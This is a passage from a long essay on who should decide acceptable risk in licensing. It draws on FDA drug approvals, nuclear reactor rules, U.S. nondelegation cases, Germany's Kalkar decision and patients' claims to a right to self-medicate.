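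The aducanumab decision raises this suspicion, since the FDA adopted its final rationale only after the committee had rejected the evidence for the first one. But the public could see the change, because the agency had to state its grounds for approving the drug. Neurologists could then dispute whether clearing plaques predicts any benefit to patients, even if that wasn't the agency's real reason. Jackson rejects the idea that agencies transmit a popular will, but describes a related way for citizens to play a part in decisions they do not make, which is that officials choose differently when they know people can object. In this case, the objections to the new rationale came too late to affect the approval. A stricter rule would require an agency that changes its main rationale to go back to its committee.

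Requiring regulators to explain their decisions also works better than leaving it up to them. Majone quotes a study of British utility regulators which found that English law at the time encouraged them not to give reasons, because the courts had nothing to review if they gave none.

### Who takes part

The third defense is that outsiders can take part before the agency decides. When making a general rule, such as the NRC's rule on the timing of hearings, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposal and considers written comments from anyone. It then issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. For individual licenses, outsiders may speak at a meeting, as they did about aducanumab, or join a hearing as a party, as a reactor's neighbors can.

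A party to a proceeding has much more power than someone who only speaks at it. In a 1966 case that Mathews describes, a federal appeals court threw out a television license because the Federal Communications Commission had refused to let a church with an interest in civil rights intervene. The commission had said, in effect, that it could look after the audience's interests itself. The court disagreed, saying that consumers are "generally among the best vindicators of the public interest". It wanted the church to take part on terms comparable to the applicant's, which letters to the commission would not allow. People who spoke at the aducanumab meeting had only a few minutes each, with no right to question Biogen's scientists or to get an answer from the FDA.

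Organized business usually participates most in processes that are open to everyone. Each company has a lot to gain or lose from a rule, while a member of the public has little at stake and can hope that somebody else will write in. *Radical Administrative Law* (Havasy, 2024), citing a study of financial reform by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec, reports that business can account for up to 93 percent of contacts with agencies, even on rules that interest much of the public. It also reports that officials working on the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, met financial companies more than 350 times before the agencies had issued any regulations. They met unions, public interest groups and other supporters of the rule 20 times in the same period.

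Comparing comments with final rules is a better way to measure influence than counting meetings, because a bank may need ten meetings to explain a technical problem that a union can raise in one. Jason and Susan Yackee made this comparison in a 2006 study. According to Havasy, they found that business comments strongly influenced the final rules, while comments from non-business groups and governments had little detectable effect. Businesses may have some of that influence because they provide better information, but the study does not support the idea that the comment process treats everyone equally.

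These figures come from rulemaking, and the balance in licensing is probably different. A drug company is always present, because it files the application and supplies most of the evidence, but there may be nobody on the other side. The patients at the aducanumab meeting mostly wanted what Biogen wanted. The people with the strongest reason to object were those who would suffer a serious bleed and get no benefit, and no one could identify them in advance. People who live near a reactor at least know that they are among those at risk.

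Havasy calls notice and comment illegitimate because agencies wait for people to come to them, which favors those who can afford to monitor proposals and draft replies. Putting the process online, as Congress ordered in 2002, left that advantage in place, and he thinks more participation of the same kind won't help. He thinks everyone a decision may affect is entitled to deliberate with the agency before it decides, and that the agency has to seek them out. He would limit private contacts between officials and interested parties, and his later article suggests subsidies for groups with few resources. The agency would still make the final decision.

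Havasy favors negotiated rulemaking, which Congress authorized in 1990. An agency lists the interests a rule will affect and forms a committee, whose members meet officials face to face and try to agree on a text. Agencies used the process increasingly during the 1990s, then largely gave it up after researchers found it did not save time. Havasy replies that saving time was the wrong test, and that the discussions make a rule more legitimate even if they end without agreement.

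Such a committee could help the FDA decide what evidence to require for Alzheimer's drugs in general. It is less suited to deciding on a single license, because an applicant who meets the legal standard is entitled to approval whatever the other participants think. The committee also needs members who can speak for large groups. Seifter (2016), in *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law*, argues that interest groups cannot convey what most of the public thinks unless their internal governance lets them find out. An Alzheimer's charity may speak for its staff, its donors or its most active families, and giving it a seat on the committee wouldn't show which.

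### Whether these theories ask too much

Mathews doubts that any agency could live up to theories of this kind. He compares them with what he calls democratic minimalism, a family of views that began with the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter thought that most citizens would never study national policy closely and could not reasonably be expected to. For him, democracy meant that leaders had to compete for votes. Mathews builds his own version on the political theorist Ian Shapiro's idea that democracy exists to prevent domination. Shapiro defines domination as the systematic disregard of people's basic interests, such as health and security, where those interests should count. On this view, people need not agree with a decision or help to write it, so long as the decision-makers take their basic interests into account.

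Under Mathews's approach, an agency would ordinarily have to show judges only that its decision was reasonable. Judges would demand more if the result was so bad for some group that officials seemed to have ignored that group altogether. Mathews would apply the same test when an agency fails to act, so patients waiting for a drug could complain of neglect, just as patients injured by one could complain of recklessness. He also thinks high standards can do harm, because an agency that must answer every conceivable objection may issue fewer rules and take longer to issue them.

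The approval of aducanumab would probably pass the minimalist test, since the FDA heard from patients, considered the bleeding, published a reason and ordered another trial. Anyone who thinks the approval was a serious mistake may conclude that the test is too weak, but a minimalist can answer that democracies make serious mistakes and that the test was meant only to catch abuses of power. The larger weakness is that the test is vague. As Mathews acknowledges, somebody still has to decide what counts as a basic interest and when an agency has disregarded it.

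Mathews also argues that not every use of public power needs democratic backing. People accept a judge's ruling because the judge is impartial and the trial was fair, and Mathews suggests that agencies can justify decisions on individual cases similarly. The need for democratic legitimacy is greatest when an agency makes policy. On that view, the NRC's finding that one plant meets its rules needs a fair hearing, while its choice of 0.1 percent needs something closer to public consent. But an agency can make policy while deciding a single case. When the FDA accepted plaque removal as grounds for approving aducanumab, it opened the same route to other companies, and in January 2023 it approved a second Alzheimer's antibody, lecanemab, on that basis.

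## The view that legislatures must settle acceptable risk themselves

Congress did not vote on the FDA's decision to accept plaque removal as grounds for approving Alzheimer's drugs. Critics of broad delegation object to officials making such choices at all, whereas defenders of agencies ask whether officials make them well. The critics regard a decision about how much danger people must live with as effectively a law, and they think a legislature that leaves it to an agency has abdicated its responsibility, however careful the agency is.

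### The charge of abdication

John Locke wrote in 1689 that the people give a legislature the power to make laws, but not to make legislators. Similarly, someone who authorizes her brother to sell her house has not authorized him to hand the job to a stranger, even one who knows more about houses. On this view, a reactor's neighbors agreed to obey what Congress enacts, but Congress enacted the words "adequate protection" and left people the neighbors never chose to decide what those words meant.

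In *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014), the law professor Philip Hamburger compares agencies' binding rules to the proclamations with which English kings such as James I tried to make law outside Parliament. Good procedure doesn't answer this objection, since a king who consulted widely would still have been legislating without Parliament.

The political scientist Theodore Lowi was more concerned with results. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), he argued that a vague statute moves political bargaining to the agency, where organized groups have the advantage, rather than ending it. The hundreds of meetings between financial companies and the officials working on the Volcker Rule fit this argument.

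David Schoenbrod, a law professor who had earlier sued on behalf of an environmental group to get lead out of gasoline, argued in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that delegation helps legislators avoid answering to voters. In his account, they take credit for passing a law that promises clean air, then join the public in blaming the agency when it imposes costs or fails to act. He objected to delegation partly because he thought it had produced too little protection, and he believed Congress would have dealt with lead sooner if its members had had to decide the matter themselves.

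These arguments are especially strong on the question of acceptable risk, which expertise alone cannot settle. A critic can let experts estimate a risk and still insist that Congress decide what to do about it.

### What Congress would decide instead

One remedy is to put numbers in the statute. Congress would vote on whether a reactor may add 0.1 percent or 1 percent to its neighbors' risk of fatal cancer, and NRC engineers would calculate whether a given plant meets the limit. Members could ask the agency to propose the figure. Setting a limit is harder for drugs, because the side effects worth accepting depend on the disease. A single limit on deadly side effects would be too loose for a rash cream or too strict for chemotherapy.

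The other remedy is a vote on each major decision. Schoenbrod would let agencies draft rules but have Congress enact them, and some bills would require this for the most costly rules. This might work for reactor licenses, because companies seldom apply to build reactors. But the FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, and each vote would attract the lobbying that Stiglitz thinks delegation helps to avoid. Applicants who meet the standard would also lose their right to approval, and opponents would lose their right to a reasoned answer.

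Congress has sometimes done as the critics would like, deciding for itself whether to allow a project and leaving an official to answer a fairly narrow factual question. In the nineteenth century, it authorized the Brooklyn Bridge on the condition that the Secretary of War found that the bridge would not obstruct navigation on the East River.

### The American cases

The U.S. Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating legislative power only twice, both times in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas, without saying when he should do so. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, an arrangement Justice Benjamin Cardozo called "delegation running riot". One code, written by a group of New York poultry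 butchers, often made it a crime to let customers choose their own chickens.

Three justices tried to revive the nondelegation doctrine in *Gundy v. United States*. Congress had passed a sex offender registration law in 2006 but left the attorney general to decide whether and how it would apply to more than 500,000 people who had committed their offenses earlier. Successive attorneys general gave different answers. The Court upheld the law. Justice Gorsuch (2019) argued in dissent that members of Congress had failed to agree on a contentious question and so "passed the potato to the Attorney General", which let them claim to have dealt with sex offenders comprehensively.

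Gorsuch would allow three kinds of delegation. Once Congress has made the policy decisions, it may let others "fill up the details". It may make a rule depend on facts that an official finds, as it did with the Brooklyn Bridge. It may also give officials discretion over matters already within their own branch's powers, such as foreign affairs. The most important test is whether Congress, and not the executive, made the policy judgments.

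Justice Samuel Alito had supplied the deciding vote to uphold the law but said he was willing to reconsider the doctrine, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had not taken part, later wrote that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration. A stricter rule therefore seemed likely, but in the next major case, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's instructions to the commission by six votes to three. Congress had told the commission to collect "sufficient" money from phone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers said Congress had to set a cap or a rate. The majority held that "sufficient" already set both a minimum and a maximum, because the statute described who should benefit and required the services to be essential, affordable and widely used.

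The majority also explained why a number may not limit an agency. Under the challengers' test, Congress could let the commission collect up to $5 trillion, vastly more than the program costs, but could not give it a tightly worded standard without a figure. Similarly, a law that capped the chance of a core melt at 1 in 100 per reactor per year would leave the NRC almost as free as before. A numerical limit on risk meets the critics' objection only if legislators make it strict enough to block a plant.

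Current licensing laws would survive a challenge under this decision. The justices cited with approval an earlier case that upheld air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", a phrase no more exact than "adequate protection". Under Gorsuch's test, the two licensing statutes might fare differently from each other. Whether a company has submitted well-controlled trials is largely a question of fact, but whether the Commission thinks a reactor would be "inimical" to public safety looks much more like a policy judgment.

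Anyone drafting a new licensing law would still have reason to be specific. The majority said that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's power affects the whole economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter, and Gorsuch accepted the same principle in his 2025 dissent. The power to license general-purpose AI models would be closer to the first kind. Congress could list the harms that count and the factors an agency must weigh, as it did when it let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs after considering their history of abuse and the danger to public health. Gorsuch wrote that the Court's reasons for upholding that law at least pointed toward the right questions. Such a list would strengthen a statute in court, but it wouldn't determine how much risk is too much. Walters (2022) warns that both hopeful and alarmed predictions about the effects of a stricter doctrine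 are speculative.

### The Kalkar reactor

German judges had faced this problem in the 1970s, in a case about a reactor license. In December 1972, the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The reactor was designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it used. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeals court thought the dangers of a plutonium economy were so great that parliament had to set more concrete criteria for breeders than the Atomic Energy Act contained. It referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

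Germany's Atomic Energy Act required applicants to take every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld it under the essential-matters rule, which requires the legislature itself to make the crucial decisions in fundamental areas, above all where they affect basic rights. The court held that whether to permit nuclear power is such a decision because it so deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions. Parliament had made that decision by passing the Act, which also laid down the essentials of licensing.

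The judges did not think parliament had to decide everything important. They wrote that the constitution gives other bodies their own democratic legitimacy, and that giving parliament a monopoly on decisions would upset the balance of power. Parliament could therefore regulate safety using terms without a fixed meaning. The court compared three such terms. A law that refers to "generally recognized technical rules" is easy to apply, because officials need only find out what most practitioners think, but it lags behind new technology. A law that refers to the "state of the art" keeps up better but is harder to apply. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to scientific knowledge. According to Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, this means the authorities must refuse a license if a precaution is scientifically necessary but not yet technically possible.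 The court called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and thought a rigid safety standard would make people less safe as knowledge advanced.

The court treated the remaining risk similarly. The Act allowed a license even when nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty, and left the executive to decide what kind and amount of risk to accept. But the chance of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower that chance had to be. The court marked the limit of this requirement only by the phrase "practical reason". Winter explains that citizens must accept the residual risk beyond that limit as "socially adequate", because demanding absolute safety would rule out licensing any technology. A neighbor can go to court to argue that an accident is more likely than the authorities assumed, but not to demand that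 they reduce the residual risk further.

The German decision falls between the two American positions. Gorsuch would probably find that it leaves too much policy to officials, while the intelligible principle test doesn't identify any decision that Congress must make itself. By the German standard, Congress made the decision it had to make about reactors in 1954, when it voted to allow private plants and require a license for each. A license requirement that officials imposed without a statute would fail that standard.

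Critics can fairly object that parliament had given breeders little scrutiny. The court accepted that legislators had not yet examined the technology and its consequences, but still held that the Act covered it. It reasoned that Kalkar was only a prototype, that a decision on wider use would not come before the 1990s, and that the legislature might have a duty to reconsider if circumstances changed. The judges left it mainly to politicians to decide when that had happened.

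Officials and courts also kept changing what counted as residual risk. Winter reports that experts commonly put the acceptable chance of a core melt with a leaking containment at less than about one in a million per reactor per year. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the authorities accepted that such an accident was more likely than they had assumed. In 2008 a federal court ruled that terrorist attacks no longer counted as residual risk, so plants had to take precautions against them.

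The larger decision did stay with elected politicians. A parliamentary commission split when it reported in 1982 on whether to start up the Kalkar reactor. The builders finished the plant in 1985, but the state government had turned against plutonium and refused the operating license. In 2002 the federal parliament banned new nuclear plants and gave existing ones production quotas equal to about 32 years of operation. It extended the quotas in 2010, then withdrew the extension in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster. German voters could find out who had supported each of these laws, although a state government had stopped Kalkar through its licensing power.

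### Numbers that go out of date

The Kalkar judges' argument for open standards is also the main practical reply to the American critics. Congress would have had to guess at any risk limit it wrote into the 1954 Act, and it would have needed to pass another law to change it.

The Delaney Clause's ban on cancer-causing additives began to cover risks that many people thought trivial as chemists learned to detect smaller traces and researchers tested more substances in animals. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the main artificial sweetener, after studies linked it to cancer in rats. Consumers protested, and Congress suspended the ban within the year.

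A critic can reasonably draw the opposite lesson, that legislators revise a standard quickly when people care about it, but most safety limits never attract as much attention as diet soda. Lowi suggested that laws setting up agencies expire after some years. This would force Congress to revisit them, but it would also let a minority of legislators threaten to end a program unless they got their way. Open standards seem better for the technical parts of a test, but they are harder to defend for the level of acceptable risk. That level changes with people's values as well as with science, and Congress could review it every decade or so.

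### What the founders allowed

American critics also claim that the framers of the Constitution meant to forbid broad delegation. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), the law professors Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that the framers had no such rule. They say Locke and his followers objected to a legislature giving its power away permanently, but not to a grant it could take back. They also point to broad grants by the earliest Congresses. Ilan Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), replies that members of those Congresses did object to delegation, as when they debated whether to let the president choose mail routes. He argues that many of the early grants concerned details or special subjects.

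Kavanaugh's concurring opinion in the 2025 case lists an early licensing law, a 1790 act that let officials license "any proper person" to trade with Indian tribes under rules the president would write. Its standard was at least as vague as "adequate protection". A supporter of the strict rule can answer that this trade was close to foreign affairs, where Gorsuch too would allow wide discretion. But the same Congress also let three officials grant patents for inventions they judged "sufficiently useful and important", and patents are harder to connect to foreign affairs. The record is too mixed to show that the founders would have rejected modern licensing. It also can't show that licensing is democratic, since the founders may have permitted undemocratic arrangements.

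### Do legislators escape blame?

Schoenbrod's argument depends on how voters behave, which researchers can test. Gorsuch reasons from legislators' incentives and writes only that they "might" seek credit and pass on the blame. If voters blamed members for writing a vague law, as Posner and Vermeule say they can, delegating would not protect those members from blame.

A laboratory experiment published in 2012 by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher offers some support. One player could either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to another player. When the second player chose the unfair division, those who lost out punished mainly that player rather than the one who had delegated. But the players were strangers dividing small sums, and there were no parties, campaigns or journalists to remind them who had delegated the choice.

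A closer test would tell randomly chosen voters about a drug that had killed patients. Some would read that their senator had voted to let the FDA judge the drug's safety, others that the senator had voted for a specific limit on side effects, and others that the senator had voted to approve the drug. If Schoenbrod is right, the senator who left the decision to the FDA would lose the least support. Researchers would also have to run the test with a drug that saved lives, because he claims that delegation lets legislators keep the credit while avoiding the blame. If delegation reduced both equally, legislators would gain much less from it.

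Election results would be more realistic evidence but harder to interpret. Researchers could compare how members who had voted for a vague standard and members who had voted for a precise one fared in elections after a disaster. But Congress may delegate the most contentious subjects, so the two groups of votes would differ in other ways too. Winter writes that Germany's governing parties feared heavy losses in state elections after Fukushima in 2011, which suggests that voters were ready to hold politicians responsible for reactors. But those parties had extended the plants' lives by statute only three months before the disaster. In the United States the NRC renews reactor licenses, so after a similar accident voters would have no recent vote on the plants' lives to hold against their representatives.

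## The view that those who bear the risk should decide

Some critics of licensing hold that when a patient with six months to live wants to try a drug, the only consent that matters is hers. On this view, a refusal in the public's name wrongs her even if the officials followed the law and most voters agree with them. She may not care whether Congress or the FDA decides how much risk is acceptable, since either way somebody else has ruled out the drug she thinks is her best chance.

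### AIDS patients at the FDA's door

By October 1988, AIDS had killed about 45,000 Americans. The FDA had approved one drug against the virus, AZT, which had severe side effects and only delayed death. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) reports that patients lived about three years on average after a diagnosis, while a drug took about ten years to win approval. Grossman's *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (2016) notes that by July 1988 the agency had granted only one of four requests for wider use of unapproved AIDS drugs. Some patients brought medicines back from abroad in their luggage.

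On October 11, more than 1,000 protesters organized by ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some lay on the steps under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Police arrested nearly 175 people.

ACT UP wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner, once they had proved safe and looked likely to work. It also wanted to end trials that gave some AIDS patients a placebo. It still wanted the agency to judge drugs, and said it was "simply asking the FDA to do it quicker". Some conservatives went further. That day the television host Pat Buchanan told Peter Staley, who had hung ACT UP's banner over the FDA's entrance, that anyone with AIDS who wanted a drug ought to be able to take it.

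The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported at the time that the crowd also chanted "We're the experts, let us in!" The protesters were demanding a part in the agency's decisions, whereas Buchanan was defending each patient's right to ignore them. The activists gained both a role in decisions and more choice for patients, though less than they wanted. Within a week the FDA issued a rule promising faster approval of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, invited activists into meetings where officials planned that research. Those meetings led to the "parallel track", which let doctors prescribe experimental AIDS drugs to patients outside the trials.

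### The case for a right to self-medicate

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan defended Buchanan's position at length in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), which she summarized in Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017). She starts from informed consent, which lets a competent adult refuse a treatment that would save her life and requires her doctor to respect the refusal. Flanigan argues that the reasons for this rule also support a right to buy unapproved drugs: people tend to do better when doctors can't overrule them, they know more than their doctors about how a treatment would fit into their lives, and, most importantly, their bodies are their own.

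Like the critics of delegation, Flanigan denies that expertise can settle which risks are acceptable. Those critics conclude that Congress should decide, but Flanigan argues that patients value different things, so a single decision for the whole country will be wrong for many of them, whether Congress or the FDA makes it.

She would keep the agency but take away its power to ban drugs. Officials would test drugs and certify the good ones, and anyone who trusted the officials could choose to take only certified drugs. Insurers could refuse to pay for the rest. Pharmacists could keep some dangerous drugs behind the counter and check that buyers were competent to choose.

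Her harshest claim is that regulators who enforce the ban on unapproved drugs kill patients. In a review of *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly calls this difficult to show. Building codes and traffic laws also lead to some deaths while preventing others, and nobody calls the people who enforce them killers. Anomaly suggests that a rule may be fair if everyone had reason to accept it before knowing whether it would help or harm them. A healthy 30-year-old might well choose to live under a strict FDA, since she can't tell whether she will one day need an untested drug or be harmed by one. This is a good argument for a general rule, but a less convincing reason to refuse an exception to someone who already knows she is dying.

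Another objection is that patients can't judge drugs, especially when they are frightened and a seller promises a cure. Certification would help those who pay attention to it. But before testing is complete, the certifier has little to report, so patients would choose with hardly any information. Flanigan can answer that volunteers in the earliest drug trials also accept largely unknown risks, and the law treats their consent as valid. But those volunteers are under close medical supervision, and they enroll only after the study's design has been reviewed.

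### Abigail Alliance and the courts

Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of cancer in 2001 after failing to get into trials of two experimental drugs. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to dying patients after Phase I, the first round of human testing, usually in 20 to 80 people. In its reply to an early version of the proposal, the agency said the plan gave almost total weight to early availability and too little to knowing the drugs' effects. It never answered the group's formal petition of 2003.

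The Alliance sued, claiming that the Constitution's guarantee of liberty lets terminally ill patients with no approved options take that risk. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

Under the Supreme Court's test, a right that the Constitution does not mention must be "deeply rooted" in the nation's history. The Alliance pointed out that the federal government did not require proof that drugs work until 1962. The majority answered that governments had regulated drug safety for much longer, starting with a Virginia law of 1736, and had added controls as science made them possible. A drug that has only passed Phase I has not yet been proven safe or effective. The judges added that a lack of old regulation does not create a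 right, since speed limits are also fairly recent and there is no constitutional right to drive at any speed one likes.

The Alliance also compared taking an experimental drug to self-defense, since the law lets a person under attack use force even at great risk to herself. The majority replied that self-defense covers only reasonable force, and that nobody yet knows whether an experimental drug will help. It cited research showing that only 5 percent of cancer drugs that enter human trials are approved. The right to refuse treatment didn't support the Alliance's claim, because that right grew out of the old rule against forcing medicine on people and doesn't entitle them to a product. Having found no fundamental right, the court asked only whether the FDA's policy was a rational way to protect patients, and held that it was.

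Judge Judith Rogers argued in dissent that the majority had misidentified the right at stake. In her view, it was the right to try to save one's own life, which the law has long respected, and the government could limit it only by proving a compelling reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008.

The majority's history is a good answer to the constitutional claim, but it doesn't settle the moral claim, because a long-standing practice can be unjust. Flanigan notes that in one 1960s study, almost 90 percent of cancer doctors said they routinely hid the diagnosis from their patients.

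The court told the Alliance to take its arguments to "Congress and the FDA", which it called the "democratic branches". It did not explain why an unelected agency belongs in that group. Supporters of early access had much more success in legislatures than in court. They persuaded 41 states to pass right-to-try laws, and Congress passed a federal one in 2018.

### Asking the FDA, or going around it

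The older way to get an unapproved drug outside a trial is expanded access, in which a doctor asks the FDA for permission to treat a particular patient. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition and no comparable alternative, and the agency must find that the possible benefit justifies the risk. The FDA usually grants emergency requests immediately over the phone. In 2016 an official told the Senate that the median time for other requests was four days. Companies can also set up programs for larger groups.

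The table adds up the single-patient requests in the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, which cover drugs and biological products such as vaccines and blood plasma.

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,777 | 1,743 | 98.1% |
| 2020 | 9,242 | 9,201 | 99.6% |
| 2021 | 2,261 | 2,248 | 99.4% |
| 2022 | 2,396 | 2,353 | 98.2% |
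| 2023 | 2,288 | 2,261 | 98.8% |
| Total | 17,964 | 17,806 | 99.1% |

More than half of these requests came in a single year, when doctors sought blood plasma from recovered patients for people with COVID-19. In an ordinary year, the FDA receives about 2,000 requests and turns down a few dozen.

The Right to Try Act removes the need for the FDA's permission. A patient with a life-threatening disease who has run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial may get a drug directly from its maker if it has passed Phase I. The drug must also still be in active development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. The patient gives written consent, and the company reports to the FDA once a year.

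Few companies have provided drugs under the Right to Try law. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024. The agency doesn't publish the number of patients. President Trump, who signed the law, has repeatedly said it saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House gave no evidence when FactCheck.org asked. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who supported the law, now says it failed.

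Neither law obliges a company to provide a drug. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, says that companies refuse far more often than the agency does. A company gains little from supplying a few very sick patients, whose deaths could complicate its application. Large companies that want FDA approval also have no reason to avoid the FDA. Johnson & Johnson says FDA oversight is needed because the agency may have safety data that others lack.

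The high approval rate leaves out patients whom a company turned away, because doctors usually apply only once a company has agreed to supply the drug. Critics quoted in Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* say that obstacles keep vast numbers of patients from applying. The figures do show that the FDA rarely makes the final refusal for an individual patient. Flanigan claims only a right against government interference, which would do little for a patient whom the manufacturer has turned away.

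### Accelerated approval and its results

Many more patients get drugs early through accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992. A company can win approval by showing that its drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The yearly number of these approvals has ranged from 6 in 2022 to 14 in 2021, and was 11 in 2025, according to *Accelerated Approvals*.

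*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so that each had at least five years for its confirmatory trial. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 22 percent had left the market and 15 percent still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years. The remaining 63 percent had regular approval. But only 43 percent of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, according to OncLive, a cancer news site. At least nine uses therefore stayed on the market without such proof. They could do so because the FDA often accepts another surrogate, such as the time before a tumor grows, as confirmation.

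These figures are counts of drugs, and a few successes could outweigh many failures. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) tried to count the patients and the years of life. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and either a final decision or the end of 2020. They compared these patients with similar patients on the treatments available at the time by combining survival results from trials with Medicare's spending records.

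By their estimate, early access added 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months per patient. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug that had shown any survival benefit, and 17 percent took one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. The estimate is still strong evidence that some patients would have died sooner under a rule of waiting for proof. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found better results for most of the drugs it studied. However, three of the four authors work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and patients in ordinary care are harder to compare fairly than patients in a randomized trial.

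The drug Makena stayed on the market for four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The FDA approved it in February 2011 to prevent premature birth, after a trial in which 37 percent of women on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on a placebo. The trial used early delivery as a surrogate for the babies' health. The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, reported in 2019 that the drug neither reduced early births nor improved the babies' health. An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 that October to recommend withdrawal. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal a year later, but the manufacturer insisted on a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the agency withdrew the drug in April 2023. Makena is also a hard case for a right to self-medicate, because a pregnant woman who took it was accepting a risk for her baby as well as for herself.

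When Biogen dropped Aduhelm, its brand of the Alzheimer's antibody aducanumab, in January 2024, nobody knew whether the drug worked. The FDA had given the company until 2030 to report on its confirmatory trial. Biogen first charged $56,000 a year for the drug and then halved the price. In April 2022, Medicare said it would pay only for patients in approved studies. Few people took the drug.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to start its confirmatory trial before it gets accelerated approval, and the company must report on progress every six months. If the trial fails, the agency can withdraw the drug after written arguments, a meeting and public comment, without the kind of hearing that kept Makena on sale. Starting early seems to help, as *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished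 confirmatory trials sooner if they had begun them before the approval. The time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 for the cancer drugs that Liu and his colleagues studied.

The FDA has since opened other fast routes. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for selected companies whose products serve national priorities, promising them a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. That November its leaders described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to very rare genetic diseases, and draft guidance followed in early 2026. These diseases may have too few patients for an ordinary trial, so the agency would rely on a known biological cause and good results in a few people. Both changes give patients drugs sooner, but the FDA still decides for them whether the risk is acceptable.

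### When early access destroys evidence

A patient's decision to take an unapproved drug can deprive later patients of information. Suppose a trial needs 300 volunteers and recruits 100 a year. If the drug goes on sale and half of the likely volunteers buy it, recruitment takes six years instead of three. Everyone who falls ill in the extra three years has to choose without the result. Trials often fail for lack of volunteers. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) cites an analysis of 905 abandoned trials in which 68 percent had stopped for reasons unrelated to their data, most often because too few people had enrolled.

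In 2020, about 100,000 Americans with COVID-19 received plasma through one expanded access program that had no comparison group, while American randomized trials struggled to recruit. Researchers in Britain randomly assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients to plasma or usual care and reported in early 2021 that plasma had not reduced deaths. If the American program had randomly assigned even a tenth of its patients, it could have shown months earlier whether plasma reduced deaths.

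AIDS activists disagreed over limiting dying people's access to drugs for the sake of reliable data, which Grossman calls the most profound division in the movement. Gregg Gonsalves, an ACT UP veteran, writes in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that the activists soon realized access alone would not save them, since many early drugs barely worked. Their slogan became "Access AND answers". Under the parallel track, companies gave drugs such as ddI free to tens of thousands of patients while other patients took part in randomized trials.

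In the mid-1990s, some of the activists asked the FDA to slow down. Time reported that members of the Treatment Action Group planned to propose an 18,000-person trial of protease inhibitors, a new kind of AIDS drug. Half the participants would get a placebo on top of standard care, and the study would last two to five years. The FDA instead approved the first of these drugs quickly, in late 1995 and early 1996. Doctors combined them with older drugs, and American deaths from AIDS fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. A five-year wait would have been disastrous. But shorter trials had already produced clear results when the FDA approved the drugs.

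Gonsalves objects to a free market in drugs mainly because permission to sell is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its studies. Flanigan could reply that under her system companies would still want certification, because insurers could refuse to pay without it. That might be enough incentive for an expensive cancer drug, but it would be a weaker one for a pill cheap enough for people to buy themselves, or for a drug whose maker suspects a proper trial would show it doesn't work.

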